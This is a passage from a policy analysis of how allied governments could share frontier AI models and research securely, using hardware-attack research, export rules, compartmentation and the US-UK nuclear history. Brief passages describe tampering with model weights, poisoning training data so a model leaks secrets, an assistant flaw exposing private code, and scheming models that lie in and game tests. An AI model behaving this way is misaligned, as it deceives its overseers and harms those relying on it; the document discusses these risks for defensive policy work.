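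Researchers with physical access to the hardware have broken this protection. In October 2025, a team from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the security firm Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail. For less than $1,000, they built a device that sits between a server's processor and its memory and records the traffic. The processor encrypts that traffic, but the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted text. The team used these repeats to work out the secret keys that Intel processors use to sign their reports, which let them forge a report. They showed that the method also undermined the protection of AI work on Nvidia's chips, which relies on the main processor's report. On AMD processors, they extracted signing keys from encryption software running inside the protected area, but not the processor's own report-signing key.

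A thief in a partner's data centre could use a forged report to convince the provider that a machine under the thief's control was protected, and the provider would then send it the key. Another team, led from KU Leuven in Belgium, attacked an older type of memory with a device that cost about 50 dollars. Intel and AMD replied that they do not promise that their designs protect against someone with physical access to the machine. Physical access is the main danger for an instance hosted abroad, though the reply is a fair answer to most customers, who worry about hackers on the internet. The equipment for both attacks is within the budget RAND gives its weakest class of attacker, but the attacks take far more skill than an amateur has.

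Attackers may also tamper with a model without stealing it. The security firm Eclypsium altered a model's weights in the memory of an Nvidia system, according to Scripps News' *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows*. In one test the altered model gave a much higher probability of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, and in another it told a user with chest pain to stay at home. The attack took less than a minute and came over the network, through either a chip that manages data traffic or a small computer that lets staff run servers remotely. It worked only with certain protections disabled, and Nvidia replied that strong memory protection blocks it. Eclypsium did not break encrypted computing, but its result matters for allies because an intelligence service might prefer shifting a partner's assessments of Taiwan to owning a copy of the model.

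Encrypted hosting is still worth having because it removes the risk from the hundreds of people who administer a data centre remotely, leaving the risk from the few who can open the cabinets. A coalition can guard against those few with cameras, seals and a rule that one custodian from each country must be present. Encryption would save little money, since the French building would still need nearly all the physical security of a site with licensed weights. Its main benefits are that the lead state could let the keys expire and that no French official would have a readable copy to lose. Computing directly on encrypted data would avoid the hardware problem, but it is far too slow for frontier models.

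### How the F-35 programme ranked its partners

Belfield's preferred precedent is the F-35, a fighter aircraft that the United States developed with allied money. He describes three tiers of partner. A country's tier reflected how much it paid, how much technology it received, which contracts its companies could bid for and how early it got aircraft. According to the Congressional Research Service, Britain, the only partner in the top tier, contributed about 2 billion dollars to development. In the second tier, Italy contributed about 1 billion and the Netherlands about 800 million. Turkey, which contributed 175 million, was in the third tier with Canada, Australia, Denmark and Norway.

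Even Britain did not get the aircraft's source code, the readable form of the software, which it wanted so that it could maintain and upgrade its own jets. In 2006 it threatened to leave the programme over access to technology, and the two governments settled the dispute by agreeing that Britain would be able to operate the aircraft independently. But in 2009 Jon Schreiber, who ran the programme's international affairs, told Reuters that no partner would receive the source code and that the United States would write and distribute the upgrades.

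Partners did get a way to adapt the F-35 without access to its inner workings. The aircraft uses mission data files to help it recognise foreign radars and missiles, and Britain and Australia share a laboratory at an American air base in Florida where their own staff prepare these files. Fine-tuning a hosted model would give an AI partner similar freedom. Israel, which was outside the three tiers, won permission to add some of its own electronics, so the limits were partly negotiable.

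Small suppliers were also a weak point in the programme. In 2017 an Australian official disclosed that a hacker had taken about 30 gigabytes of data, some of it on the F-35, from an aerospace contractor with around 50 employees. One person looked after all the contractor's computers, and some systems still had default passwords. None of the data was classified, but American rules restricted its export. The tiers determined what each government received, but they did not ensure that every company under that government was equally careful with it.

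Turkey's removal from the F-35 programme tested whether a lead state could withdraw access. Turkey had planned to buy about 100 of the jets, but it also bought the S-400, a Russian air defence system. American officials feared that the S-400's radar would collect data on the F-35 and help Russia detect it. Russia delivered the first parts on 12 July 2019, and five days later the United States announced that it was removing Turkey from the programme. Turkey's first jets were still at a training base in Arizona and stayed there.

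The United States could keep the aircraft because it still had them in its possession. Even so, Turkey's removal from the program was slow and costly for both sides. Turkish companies made more than 900 parts, and the Pentagon estimated that setting up other suppliers would cost $500 to $600 million. Some Turkish firms kept delivering parts well after the Pentagon's first deadline of March 2020. The United States also could not take back what Turkish engineers and pilots had already learned.

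An F-35 delivered to Turkey would have become less useful over time without American spare parts and software. A copy of the weights would run for as long as Turkey had chips, so a lead state has much less power over a partner that holds weights than over one that holds aircraft. In a comparable AI case, a partner with hosted access might buy its data centre equipment from a hostile state's supplier. The lead state could cut off the partner's access within minutes, leaving it with only its saved answers. But if the partner made something the coalition needed, as the Netherlands makes chip machinery, the lead state would have to consider what the partner might withhold in return.

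### OpenAI's weights at Los Alamos

OpenAI has already placed the weights of a leading model on a U.S. government computer. Its *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* announced an agreement to deploy one of the company's reasoning models, with help from Microsoft, on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos. According to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, OpenAI staff arrived in May 2025 with armed guards and locked metal briefcases containing the o3 model's weights.

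In an announcement on 28 August, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) describes o3 on Venado, which was by then on a classified network, as a resource shared by Los Alamos and the two other American weapons laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. The uses it lists include studying how plutonium ages and protecting against biological threats. The announcement does not mention the briefcases and guards, so those details come from Vox's reporting.

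This is close to licensed weights on the ladder. The computers have no internet connection, so OpenAI cannot monitor requests or switch the model off remotely. To keep some influence, it planned to have researchers with security clearances review selected uses and advise on safety, as Engadget's *OpenAI partners with US National Laboratories on research and nuclear weapon safety* reported when the company announced the agreement. A coalition could copy that arrangement by stationing a few of the developer's cleared staff at a partner's site.

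Isolation has drawbacks. Vox reports that the move to the secure network cut off several scientific projects that had been using Venado, and that Los Alamos planned two new supercomputers partly for that reason. An isolated model also goes out of date unless someone replaces it. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, and three weeks later the laboratory's announcement described o3 as the company's latest reasoning model. This helps security, because a thief who got into Venado a year later would have found a model well behind the frontier. But a partner would have to either accept regular deliveries, each with its own risk, or fall steadily behind.

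Isolation does not stop every attack either. *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, warns that attackers can still reach closed networks. It also warns against overlooking the added risk of doing frontier AI work near a weapons laboratory, where a break-in aimed at commercial AI secrets could also reveal something about nuclear work. An ally with its own weapons laboratory, such as Britain or France, would face the same problem if it put the model there.

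The three laboratories have also shown, in a pilot project, how members could train a model together while keeping their data separate. Each laboratory trained the same model on its own data, and software then averaged the three sets of weights and sent the result back for another round. Homeland Security News Wire's *Three National Security Laboratories, One AI Model* reports that one written agreement covered both the handling of data and the transfer of weights. For allies, this method would protect each member's data but expose the model, because every participant holds a full copy of the weights after every round. It would suit a modest shared model for analysing intelligence much better than a frontier model.

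Los Alamos is good evidence that a company will hand over weights when it trusts the site, but much weaker evidence about sharing them with allies. The laboratory already had guards, cleared staff and decades of experience with nuclear secrets, and it answers to the same government and courts as OpenAI. If a French laboratory refused to return the weights, an American court could do very little.

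### What American law allows

For a few months in 2025, American regulations set out which allies could receive weights. The Commerce Department published its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* on 15 January, in the last week of the Biden administration, and gave companies until 15 May to comply with most of it. The rule required a licence to export the weights of closed models (those whose developers had not released the weights publicly) if training had taken more than 10²⁶ operations. It exempted any closed model weaker than the best open one, because rivals could already download a better model.

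The rule gave eighteen allies and partners special treatment, including Britain, Canada, France, Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan. A company headquartered in one of them could receive chips and weights there without an individual licence if it met the rule's conditions. All the partners in the invented case were on the list, so the French data centre could probably have qualified. Most other countries could buy only a limited number of chips and needed a licence for weights, while the rule shut out China and other arms-embargoed states almost entirely. The rule did not require a licence for hosted use, so in effect its main legal line fell between the fourth and fifth rungs of the ladder.

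The list divided America's allies. Poland, Portugal and Greece, all NATO members, were left in the middle group, as were Israel and Switzerland. The list included only 10 of the European Union's 27 members, although companies move equipment and data freely within the EU's single market. The European Commission objected publicly on the day the government announced the rule.

On 13 May 2025, two days before the deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it. The Commerce Department argued that the rule would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-class status. The department promised a replacement, but at the start of 2026 there was still no general rule on weights.

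The law is therefore looser than in the original plan and harder to predict. Older controls still require licences for advanced chips to China and some other destinations, and they restrict any form of help to foreign military and weapons programmes. The withdrawal removed the main legal obstacle to a civilian body in a close ally receiving closed weights, but it also removed the promise that 18 named countries would be treated alike. The government can still restrict a particular company or model at short notice, as it did in June 2026. A partner that wants to rely on access for years would need an agreement between governments that sets the terms, including how much warning it would get before losing access.

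## Need-to-know rules for shared research

Joint research is harder to protect than joint use because researchers have to learn the methods they work on. The provider can close a Dutch official's account at any time, but a Canadian researcher who helped design the next model keeps what she learned. Need-to-know rules can limit how much she learns by letting each cleared person see only what their own task requires.

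Limits on the rate of output can make weights take years to steal, but they do very little to protect a method. Even at ten kilobytes a second, a thief needs less than a second to send a page describing how the developer trained a model. A researcher can also leave with the page memorised.

### How methods leak

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues based their insight security levels partly on a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. Ten experts attended, and ten more sent in their judgements. The experts rated how feasible each route to theft was for each of RAND's five classes of attacker. Of the 44 routes on the final list, 38 come from RAND's earlier study of weights. The other six are specific to insights, mainly because people can give away an idea by talking about it or leaving it in view.

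Three of the new routes are surveillance from outside a building, surveillance devices hidden inside it, and looking over a researcher's shoulder. The fourth is a former employee, who may not realise that something she knows is secret. The fifth is elicitation. For example, a stranger at a conference dinner might make a slightly wrong claim about training a model and wait for a researcher to correct it. The sixth is tampering with training data so that a model later copies secrets to a place the thief can reach.

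The experts consistently named human intelligence, the recruitment and manipulation of people, as the most serious threat. A coalition would give foreign intelligence officers more people to approach, in more countries, and many of those people would come from universities, where discussing one's work is normal. The experts also thought that even amateurs could exploit exposed passwords, badly configured systems and careless former staff, so a partner that neglects basic security is vulnerable to almost anyone.

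Four of the panel's members specialised in security engineering and four in security leadership, but only one in AI research and one in AI safety. The panel's views on how secrets leak therefore deserve more weight than its views on how much secrecy slows scientists down.

### What each level costs researchers

From ISL2 upwards, the main defence is compartmentation, which divides a programme into parts so that few people know more than one. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe ISL1 as ordinary security, with no compartments. The levels are cumulative, so each row of the table adds to the one above.

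| Level | How the organisation separates its insights | New limits on researchers | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISL2 | Managers share sensitive work only with the teams that need it | Approved channels for messages, security training, exit procedures | Very small |
| ISL3 | Formal compartments with codewords, membership lists and separate confidentiality agreements | No personal devices or removable drives for AI research; monitoring for unusual behaviour | Noticeable delays when teams work together |
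| ISL4 | Separate encryption keys for each compartment; software that tracks copies | Two people to open the most sensitive material; approval for foreign travel; disclosure of risky relationships; no outside AI coding assistants | Much less freedom at work and in private life |
| ISL5 | Separate sealed buildings, staff and suppliers for the top compartments | No remote work; travel bans for some; possibly living on site | Security comes first even when systems fail |

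The study illustrates these steps with an invented researcher, Dr Chen, who chooses training data. Another team has found a recipe for training models with much less computing power, and she needs to know how well it works with different mixes of data. At ISL2, her manager asks the other team's leader, who sends a summary instead of the recipe. At ISL3, someone cleared for the recipe writes a version without the secret details and sends it through a channel that records every transfer. Unusual requests trigger an alert.

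At ISL4, two members of the recipe team must approve the transfer. Dr Chen's copy carries a hidden marker, and software restricts any document she bases on it. At ISL5, she does not know who works on the recipe. Administrators who cannot read the technical content pass on her question, two researchers write the answer, a security officer checks it, and two people hand it over on a removable drive.

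Dr Chen gets an answer each time, but only to the question she asked. If the recipe team has noticed something odd about her data that she didn't ask about, she may not hear of it. That loss is hard to measure, and it may well do more harm than the delay. The ISL5 rule that nobody may belong to two top compartments at once makes the problem worse, because AI research often depends on people who can combine ideas from several areas.

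ISL4 also includes planting slightly different versions of a secret, such as a training recipe with one altered setting, so that a leaked copy can be traced to its source. Among allies, this could reveal which partner had lost the secret. But it could also ruin an ally's expensive experiment, and most partners would be unhappy to learn that the lead state had been sending them false settings.

ISL5 is an even worse fit for a coalition because it restricts the most sensitive insights to people cleared under a single national system and rules out routine sharing with foreign governments or staff. As written, the Canadians in the invented case could work at ISL4 but not at ISL5. The members could create a common clearance system and argue that it was equivalent to a national one, though each country would still rely on the others' police and intelligence files. Otherwise the lead state would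 have to keep its most sensitive insights in an all-American compartment, which partners who contribute talent are likely to resent.

The experts disagreed about whether the upper levels are worth the cost. Several from ordinary computer security doubted the need for shielded rooms and soundproofing, while most from the intelligence world considered them essential against states. Both groups largely agreed that the threat was real and the measures costly. Whether the measures are justified therefore depends on how valuable the particular secret is, and a coalition would need to agree on that value before it could agree on the rules.

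### What compartments can limit

In a hypothetical coalition of 1,000 researchers, each has an independent 0.1 per cent chance of leaking in a year, somewhat higher than the rate for known spies at wartime Los Alamos. The chance that at least one leaks that year is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. If there are no compartments and everyone knows everything, that is also the chance of losing the whole programme.

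Dividing the researchers into ten compartments of 100 does not change the 63 per cent annual chance of a leak, because the same number of people could still leak, but each leak gives away only one part of the research. However, some people have to see all the parts to make them work together. If 20 of the 1,000 are coordinators with full access, the chance that at least one of them leaks everything is 1 − 0.999²⁰, or about 2 per cent a year.

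| Arrangement (invented figures) | Some leak within a year | One person leaks everything within a year |
|---|---|---|
| No compartments | 63% | 63% |
| Ten compartments, 20 coordinators | 63% | 2% |
| Ten compartments, 120 coordinators | 63% | 11% |

In a coalition, six governments might each insist on 20 coordinators of their own, as in the last row, for fairness or because they do not trust one another's reports. That would raise the risk of a total loss more than fivefold without adding any researchers. A common staff of 20, chosen from all six countries, would be far safer if the members could accept it.

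Coordinators are also the people a foreign intelligence service would most like to recruit. If its efforts made each of the 20 coordinators ten times as likely to leak, the yearly chance of losing everything would rise from 2 to 18 per cent. The strictest vetting and monitoring should therefore apply to them first.

Compartments are less effective over long periods. After five years, each group of 100 has about a 39 per cent chance of having leaked, so on average about four of the ten parts would have leaked. A rival who has four parts may be able to work out some of the others. Compartments therefore suit methods that will be out of date in a year or two much better than ones that stay useful for a decade.

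AI tools can also leak information between compartments. A coding assistant that can search every compartment may suggest a secret method to a programmer who isn't authorized to see it. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, a security researcher showed in 2025 that attackers could use a flaw in GitHub Copilot Chat, a widely used assistant, to extract code from private files. A coalition would need a separate assistant for each compartment, or one that checks each user's permissions before it searches.

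The example's weakest assumption is that the ten parts are equally valuable. One short idea may be worth more than all the rest. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mention the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind modern language models, as a compact and transformative idea. If a coalition had invented it in secret, most of its teams would have needed to know about it because their work would have built on it. If all 1,000 researchers knew, the chance of a leak would return to 63 per cent.

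Restricting the idea to ten people would cut the chance of a leak to about 1 per cent a year, but only those ten could then improve it. A middle course is to put the idea into software that other teams can run but not read. This would work better for a trick that speeds up training than for a new design, which other teams would have to understand to build on. Outsiders may also infer an idea from a released model's speed or behaviour, which compartments cannot prevent.

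### How states pass secrets to each other

Allied governments already exchange secrets every day, and a coalition could reuse much of that system. Under it, governments can accept each other's security clearances instead of repeating the vetting, so a Canadian researcher could start work without waiting months for an American investigation. But a government that relies on an ally's vetting also inherits its mistakes, as the United States did when it accepted Britain's clearance of Klaus Fuchs, who was spying for the Soviet Union.

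Classified-information agreements set out how each side must treat what the other sends. *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (Pistillo and Stix, 2024) describes the European Union's agreements with Britain and the United States, which require the recipient to protect the information at least as well as the sender does, keep it in secure buildings and show it only to people with security clearance. Such agreements also have to match up the countries' classification labels, since the American scale starts at "confidential" and the British one at "official".

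Countries can agree on classification labels more easily than they can match each other's security practices. Two countries can both promise to protect a file as "secret" while one checks its staff far more often. An agreement between governments also does not by itself protect a method that a private company holds as a trade secret. The lead state would have to classify the method or put similar duties into contracts. The company might object to either, partly because classification would limit where it could use its own invention.

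Many agreements also require originator consent, so the recipient may not pass the information on without the sender's approval. The EU's agreement with Britain requires this approval in writing. The rule works well for an intelligence report with a single author, but a training method that combines American, British and Canadian ideas has no single originator, so any of the three governments could block its release to France. The members would have to decide at the start who controls joint results, perhaps by giving that power to one common office.

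Releasability markings show in advance who may receive a document. The American label "REL TO FVEY", for example, permits release to the Five Eyes, and "REL TO NATO" to the alliance. Neither suits the invented coalition. The first would leave out Japan, France and the Netherlands, while the second would leave out Japan and include more than two dozen countries with no part in the project. The coalition would need its own marking, and further markings for each compartment.

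Pistillo and Stix recommend two other American practices. Special access programmes add restrictions to a subject within an existing level of secrecy, much like RAND's compartments. A tearline separates the part of a report that partners may see from the part that reveals how an agency obtained the information. In a report on AI, partners might read that a model can find serious flaws in a certain kind of software, but not how the testers got it to do so. An ally could then repair its software without learning the method.

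All these tools control documents better than they control what people remember. An honest researcher can check a document's marking to see what she may discuss, which is useful because many leaks are accidental. But the marking can't stop her from using what she has learned when she joins another project five years later.

### Which test results allies should see

Test results are the clearest case for sharing because a dangerous ability found in one country's model may soon threaten every other country. Pistillo and Stix, of the British research organisation Apollo Research, say developers usually report such abilities only when they release a model. They want developers instead to tell a government AI safety institute as soon as internal tests reveal a warning sign, and the institutes to alert each other.

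Their proposal divides the path to a dangerous ability into zones, each containing skills that a model must have before it can reach the next. Their example is scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. An early zone includes the ability to reason about human oversight. A later one includes a model's ability to lie about what it can do in a test, and the last includes the ability to game tests without anyone noticing. Security would increase with each zone, and the institutes could classify the information if necessary.

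The zones would give allies time to prepare, but developers and governments would first have to agree on what belongs in each. Models may also acquire skills in an unexpected order. More seriously, secrecy would increase as the danger approaches, so the most urgent warnings would reach the fewest people. A coalition could avoid this by classifying the test method more strictly and releasing a short warning more widely, since a hospital network, for example, doesn't need the method to repair its computers.

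Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, is more cautious. She asks what the British and American institutes, which both governments have since renamed, should share with an international network of similar bodies. She considers whether a leak would help somebody build stronger models or misuse them, and whether sharing would make the institutes lose the companies' trust. An institute that cannot demand access needs that trust because it depends on companies to grant access.

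| Thurnherr's category | What it includes | Her recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| "No Brainers" | Testing standards, risk-management standards, definitions of incidents, testing software | Share by default |
| "Gray Area" | Early safety research, detailed test methods, test results once a model is public, forecasts | Decide case by case |
| "High Trust" | Test results before release, access to unreleased models, algorithmic secrets, detailed reports of break-ins at AI companies | Keep from the network, but perhaps share with particular allies |

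Pistillo and Stix disagree with Thurnherr about sharing results from before a model's release. Pistillo and Stix want institutes to exchange them early, while Thurnherr would keep them from the network because they could show a competitor which research directions are promising. Pistillo and Stix would send results only to institutes that can protect them, and Thurnherr leaves room for deals between two trusted allies, which narrows the disagreement. In 2024, the British institute had already given its American counterpart the results of its tests on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

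A coalition of six could reasonably put more in the middle category than a loose network could, if every member met the same security standard. It could tell all six institutes at once that a model had entered a dangerous zone, and share the full results only with those helping to test it. Even safety research can be sensitive because, as Thurnherr points out, work that makes AI systems safer also makes them more reliable. Someone would have to judge each case, and companies that fear losing a secret would push for less sharing.

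### What secrecy costs research and safety

OpenAI strictly compartmentalized work on its o1 model through a practice called "information tenting". Only staff with specific permission could discuss the model with the people developing it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*. City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle* reports that this frustrated some teams and slowed collaboration. SiliconANGLE (2025) notes that the account of OpenAI's tighter security came from the *Financial Times*, which relied on unnamed people close to the company. Nobody has published figures for how much time OpenAI lost. It did finish o1, so the practice was evidently workable for one company with a single management.

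The Manhattan Project is better evidence. General Leslie Groves wanted each scientist to know what his own job required and nothing more. Edward Condon, the associate director of Los Alamos, resigned after a few weeks, in the spring of 1943, partly because he thought such rules would make the work impossible. Robert Oppenheimer, the director, then won an exception that let scientists at Los Alamos discuss the whole bomb at a weekly meeting, though Groves kept much stricter barriers between Los Alamos and the other sites.

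The physicist Richard Feynman described two effects of those rules in a 1975 lecture. The first concerned young army technicians who ran calculating machines at Los Alamos without knowing what the numbers were for. They had solved three problems in nine months. After Oppenheimer got permission to tell them about the bomb, they solved nine in three months. Feynman credited their new enthusiasm, but the group had also begun to run several problems at once, so openness cannot explain all of the ninefold gain.

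The second effect was more dangerous. Workers at the uranium plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, were storing uranium dissolved in water. They did not know that water slows neutrons and so lets a much smaller amount of enriched uranium start a chain reaction. One of the Los Alamos physicists, who did know this, noticed the danger on a visit. Oppenheimer sent Feynman to explain the physics, and the plant changed its design. If the visitor had not happened to see the tanks, the secrecy rules could have killed people.

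Secrecy could cause a similar failure in AI. One team might learn that a training method makes models deceive their testers, while a team in another compartment uses the method without knowing this. *AI Security Priorities* warns that when one organisation discovers a security failure, others often don't learn of it until it happens again. Its expert panel ranked better sharing of such incidents as the second most important task in the field. The paper recommends a dedicated body to remove company secrets from reports and pass on the lessons quickly, since a warning about AI may be out of date within months.

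Barriers also lead teams to repeat each other's failed experiments. If five national teams each spend $2 million on the same dead end, the four repeats waste $8 million. However, Thurnherr points out that some duplication is valuable in a young field, because separate institutes can catch each other's mistakes. A coalition should pay for repeated tests of important safety claims but share its failed experiments internally, unless the failures reveal a valuable method.

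Overly strict vetting can drive away staff and, as *AI Security Priorities* warns, leave only one person cleared to do a vital task. The work then stops if that person falls ill or resigns.

American intelligence agencies have moved back and forth on how widely to share information. By March 2000 the CIA knew that one of the future hijackers of 11 September 2001 had flown to Los Angeles, but nobody put him on a watchlist until August 2001. The 9/11 Commission blamed a habit of guarding information too closely and recommended in 2004 that agencies treat sharing as a duty. The State Department made many diplomatic cables available on a military network that hundreds of thousands of people could use.

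In 2010 Chelsea Manning, an army intelligence analyst in Iraq, gave WikiLeaks about 250,000 diplomatic cables. The State Department then cut off the military's classified network from its cable database, and the military restricted removable drives. In October 2011 President Obama ordered agencies to set up programmes against insider threats while continuing to share information. After Edward Snowden's leaks in 2013, the director of the National Security Agency said the agency would cut its number of system administrators by about 90 per cent.

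Cutting off the database also stopped honest analysts from reading the cables. A limit on how many cables one person could copy would have prevented most of the loss with much less disruption to their work, because few analysts need to copy a quarter of a million cables. An AI coalition could use such limits to protect large collections of code and documents while letting researchers read across compartments when they have a good reason. It would still need much tighter rules for the few methods that can be described on a single page.

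## What excluding allies costs: the nuclear partnership from 1943 to 1958

Rules that keep a secret from an ally also give the ally less reason to stay in the partnership, as the United States learned with Britain. The two countries worked together on the atomic bomb during the Second World War, but the United States cut off most exchange in 1946. By the time it resumed the exchange in 1958, Britain had built its own atomic and hydrogen bombs.

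### When an ally stays

Allies are free to leave, so a coalition lasts only while each member prefers it to the alternatives. A member should stay as long as

(1 − q)V + I − S > max(A, J)

The right-hand side is whichever of A and J is larger.

| Term | Meaning | How secrecy rules move it |
|---|---|---|
| V | What the promised access is worth to the ally | Falls when compartments let the ally see less |
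| q | The chance that the lead state cuts off access | Rises if officials can suspend access at will, or if the agreement is so secret that a new government may not know about it |
| I | What the ally's say over the project is worth | Falls if the ally can't see the plans and test results it would need to argue its case |
| S | The ally's security costs, including lost freedom to hire and to work with others | Rises with each new rule |
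| A | What the ally could get alone | Rises with the know-how its staff bring home; falls if the ally closes its own programme to join |
| J | What it could get with other partners | Falls if members may not tell outsiders anything |

Suppose an ally values full access at 100 and its influence at 10, sees a 10 per cent chance of losing access, and pays 15 for security. Membership is then worth 85, so the ally stays if its best alternative, a joint project with other allies, is worth 60. If its security costs doubled, membership would be worth 70 and it would still stay. But if the chance of a cut-off rose to 40 per cent, membership would be worth only 55 and the ally would leave, even though nobody had yet withheld anything. With these invented figures, the ally would rather pay for strict security than depend on an unreliable partner.

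The formula may understate the danger of a cut-off, because an ally that closed its own laboratories to join would be left without them too. Sharing know-how raises both V and A, so the researchers who make an ally most useful to the project also make it easier for that ally to leave. Hosted access raises V but changes A much less.

### How Britain got into the American project

Britain turned down the first chance of a joint project. In July 1941 a committee of British scientists set out how to build a uranium bomb, and Roosevelt then proposed working together. According to Brown's *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation*, the British showed no enthusiasm because they thought they were ahead. A year later Britain couldn't spare the steel or skilled workers for even a pilot plant to separate uranium. John Anderson, the minister in charge, warned that Britain's early research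 was "a dwindling asset".

By then some Americans saw little reason to include Britain. Wellerstein (2012), in *Conant on the Role of the British in the Manhattan Project*, describes a letter of December 1942 in which James Conant, a senior American science adviser, argued for excluding it. Conant thought the only reason to share military secrets with an ally was to help win the war, and that telling Britain how to produce material for bombs would not help because Britain was not producing any. He also thought secrets would be easier to control if Britain were left out. He accepted that Canada might respond by withholding heavy water, which some reactors need, or even uranium ore.

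The restrictions soon caused resentment. In February 1943 Churchill (1943) complained by telegram to Harry Hopkins, Roosevelt's assistant, that the American War Department wanted reports on British experiments while refusing to say anything about its own. He eventually persuaded Roosevelt to overrule the advisers.

The two leaders signed the *Quebec Agreement* (1943) on 19 August. Each promised not to use the bomb against anyone else, or tell anyone else about it, without the other's consent. A Combined Policy Committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian would oversee the work. In return, Churchill let the American president decide what industrial benefits Britain would receive after the war.

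The agreement set three levels of access to information. Committee members and their immediate technical advisers could discuss everything. Scientists in the two countries who worked on the same part of the project could exchange information fully. For the design and operation of large plants, the committee would approve only exchanges that helped to finish the bomb sooner.

General Groves used the last of these rules to withhold information about plants, as his biographer Robert Norris explains in a comment on Wellerstein's article. British scientists made major contributions to the bomb at Los Alamos, but only one of them visited Hanford, where the Americans produced plutonium. The Canadians had a seat on the committee but learned very little. Wellerstein concludes that Conant was right to worry about secrecy, since Fuchs came with the British, but wrong to think that Britain had nothing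 to offer.

### Two promises and the McMahon Act

In September 1944 Churchill and Roosevelt agreed to continue "full collaboration" after Japan's defeat, for military and commercial purposes, unless both sides decided to end it. The US State Department's *Aide-Mémoire of Conversation Between the President and the Prime Minister* (1944) contains the text. But Roosevelt had not consulted his experts. Vannevar Bush, who directed American wartime science, wrote in his *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944) that this disturbed him. Roosevelt died the following April, and when a British representative mentioned the agreement in June, the Americans could not find their copy.

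The next promise was less secret but too vague. In November 1945 President Truman and the British and Canadian prime ministers called for "full and effective cooperation" on atomic energy. Arneson's *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations* describes the quarrel that followed. Clement Attlee, the British prime minister, expected help with plutonium reactors because Britain had given up its own work during the war. Truman replied that the promise covered only basic science and that nobody had told him otherwise when he signed. His officials also disliked the idea of helping build such reactors in a country as exposed to attack as Britain.

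Congress settled the argument in August 1946 by passing the McMahon Act, formally the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. An early draft allowed some exchange with other countries, but Brown reports that the discovery of a Soviet spy ring in Canada, which led to Nunn May's arrest, strengthened those who wanted none. The final act barred exchange on industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress was satisfied that international safeguards worked. It also classed nearly all data on bombs, bomb material and nuclear power as "restricted data". Anyone who passed on such data to benefit a foreign country faced up to 20 years in prison, or death if the aim was to harm the United States.

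The act let later treaties override it if the Senate approved them. Roosevelt's wartime agreements did not qualify because they were older and Congress had never voted on them. Keeping the agreements secret had allowed them to be signed quickly, but it also made them easy to discard.

### Britain builds its own bomb

In January 1947 a small group of British ministers secretly decided to build a bomb. They left out the main economic ministers, who might have objected to the cost. Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary, argued that Britain could not "acquiesce in an American monopoly" (quoted in Brown).

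Britain still had some leverage, and its best bargaining asset was uranium ore. The allies were splitting new ore equally, and by the end of 1947 more than 3,000 tonnes had piled up in Lancashire while American plants ran short. Bush, in *British Plutonium Production*, confirms that the Americans reopened talks when their shortage became acute. Under the modus vivendi, a deal made in January 1948, the Americans got most of the available ore and Britain lost its veto over use of the bomb. In return, the two sides agreed to exchange information in nine areas. The Americans could interpret that promise as they liked, and Arneson concedes that they were more restrictive in practice than the British wanted.

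According to Brown, the official who told the joint committee that Britain was making atomic weapons was Donald Maclean, a Soviet spy, so Moscow presumably knew as well.

After the first Soviet test in August 1949, Britain asked for complete collaboration. The Americans offered to make some of their bombs available if Britain cut back its programme. Britain refused to depend on another country for such an important weapon, but offered to limit its programme in return for American bombs. Several powerful American officials and senators already opposed such a deal, and the talks stopped after British police arrested Fuchs in February 1950.

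FCO Historians argue that the Fuchs case did not change the fundamentals of atomic cooperation, while Brown says that it ended the small remaining chance of a joint programme. These accounts are compatible, because there was very little cooperation left to lose. British resentment lasted, and in a parliamentary debate recorded in Hansard (1951), an MP called the whole atomic relationship since 1945 "a very sad and sorry one". That October, US Congress' *Public Law 235* (1951) allowed a narrow exception to the ban, which required a decision by the president and notice to Congress's atomic committee.

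Britain exploded its first bomb, a plutonium device, off Western Australia in October 1952. It was better than the American bombs of 1946 but several years behind the latest ones. A month later, the United States tested a hydrogen device. The congressional committee saw little to gain from sharing with Britain.

### What both sides lost

Exclusion hurt Britain mainly by making it spend time and money on problems that the Americans had already solved. John Corner, a British weapons scientist, estimated that his colleagues gained two years of knowledge when exchange resumed. Adopting an American warhead design also cut the cost of a British hydrogen bomb from £1.2 million to £500,000.

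The Americans lost access to British ideas, some of which turned out to be useful, and most of their influence over the British programme. Exclusion also had a security benefit that accounts of the period tend to underrate. It kept many of America's postwar improvements from Fuchs, who worked at Harwell until 1950. Under full exchange he would probably have seen them, and he could have passed them to Moscow. However, exclusion also encouraged Britain to create secrets of its own at Harwell, where he had excellent access.

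Whether exclusion was worth it therefore depends on the date. The security case for it was strong in the late 1940s, although the Americans didn't yet know about Fuchs. By the mid-1950s Fuchs and Maclean were gone, Britain had introduced much more thorough background checks for sensitive posts, and the Soviet Union had its own hydrogen bomb. The ban now protected much less, but both allies were still paying for duplicate work.

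### How exchange resumed in 1958

Congress loosened the law in 1954, and an agreement the next year let Britain receive some information on the military use of atomic weapons. In 1956 Eisenhower offered Britain submarine reactor technology, but he withdrew the offer after the congressional committee questioned whether it was legal and whether British security was good enough.

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957. Within a week Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, wrote to Eisenhower proposing that they pool their efforts. They met later that month, and Eisenhower promised to ask Congress to change the law. On 8 November Britain successfully tested a hydrogen bomb, after earlier attempts had fallen short.

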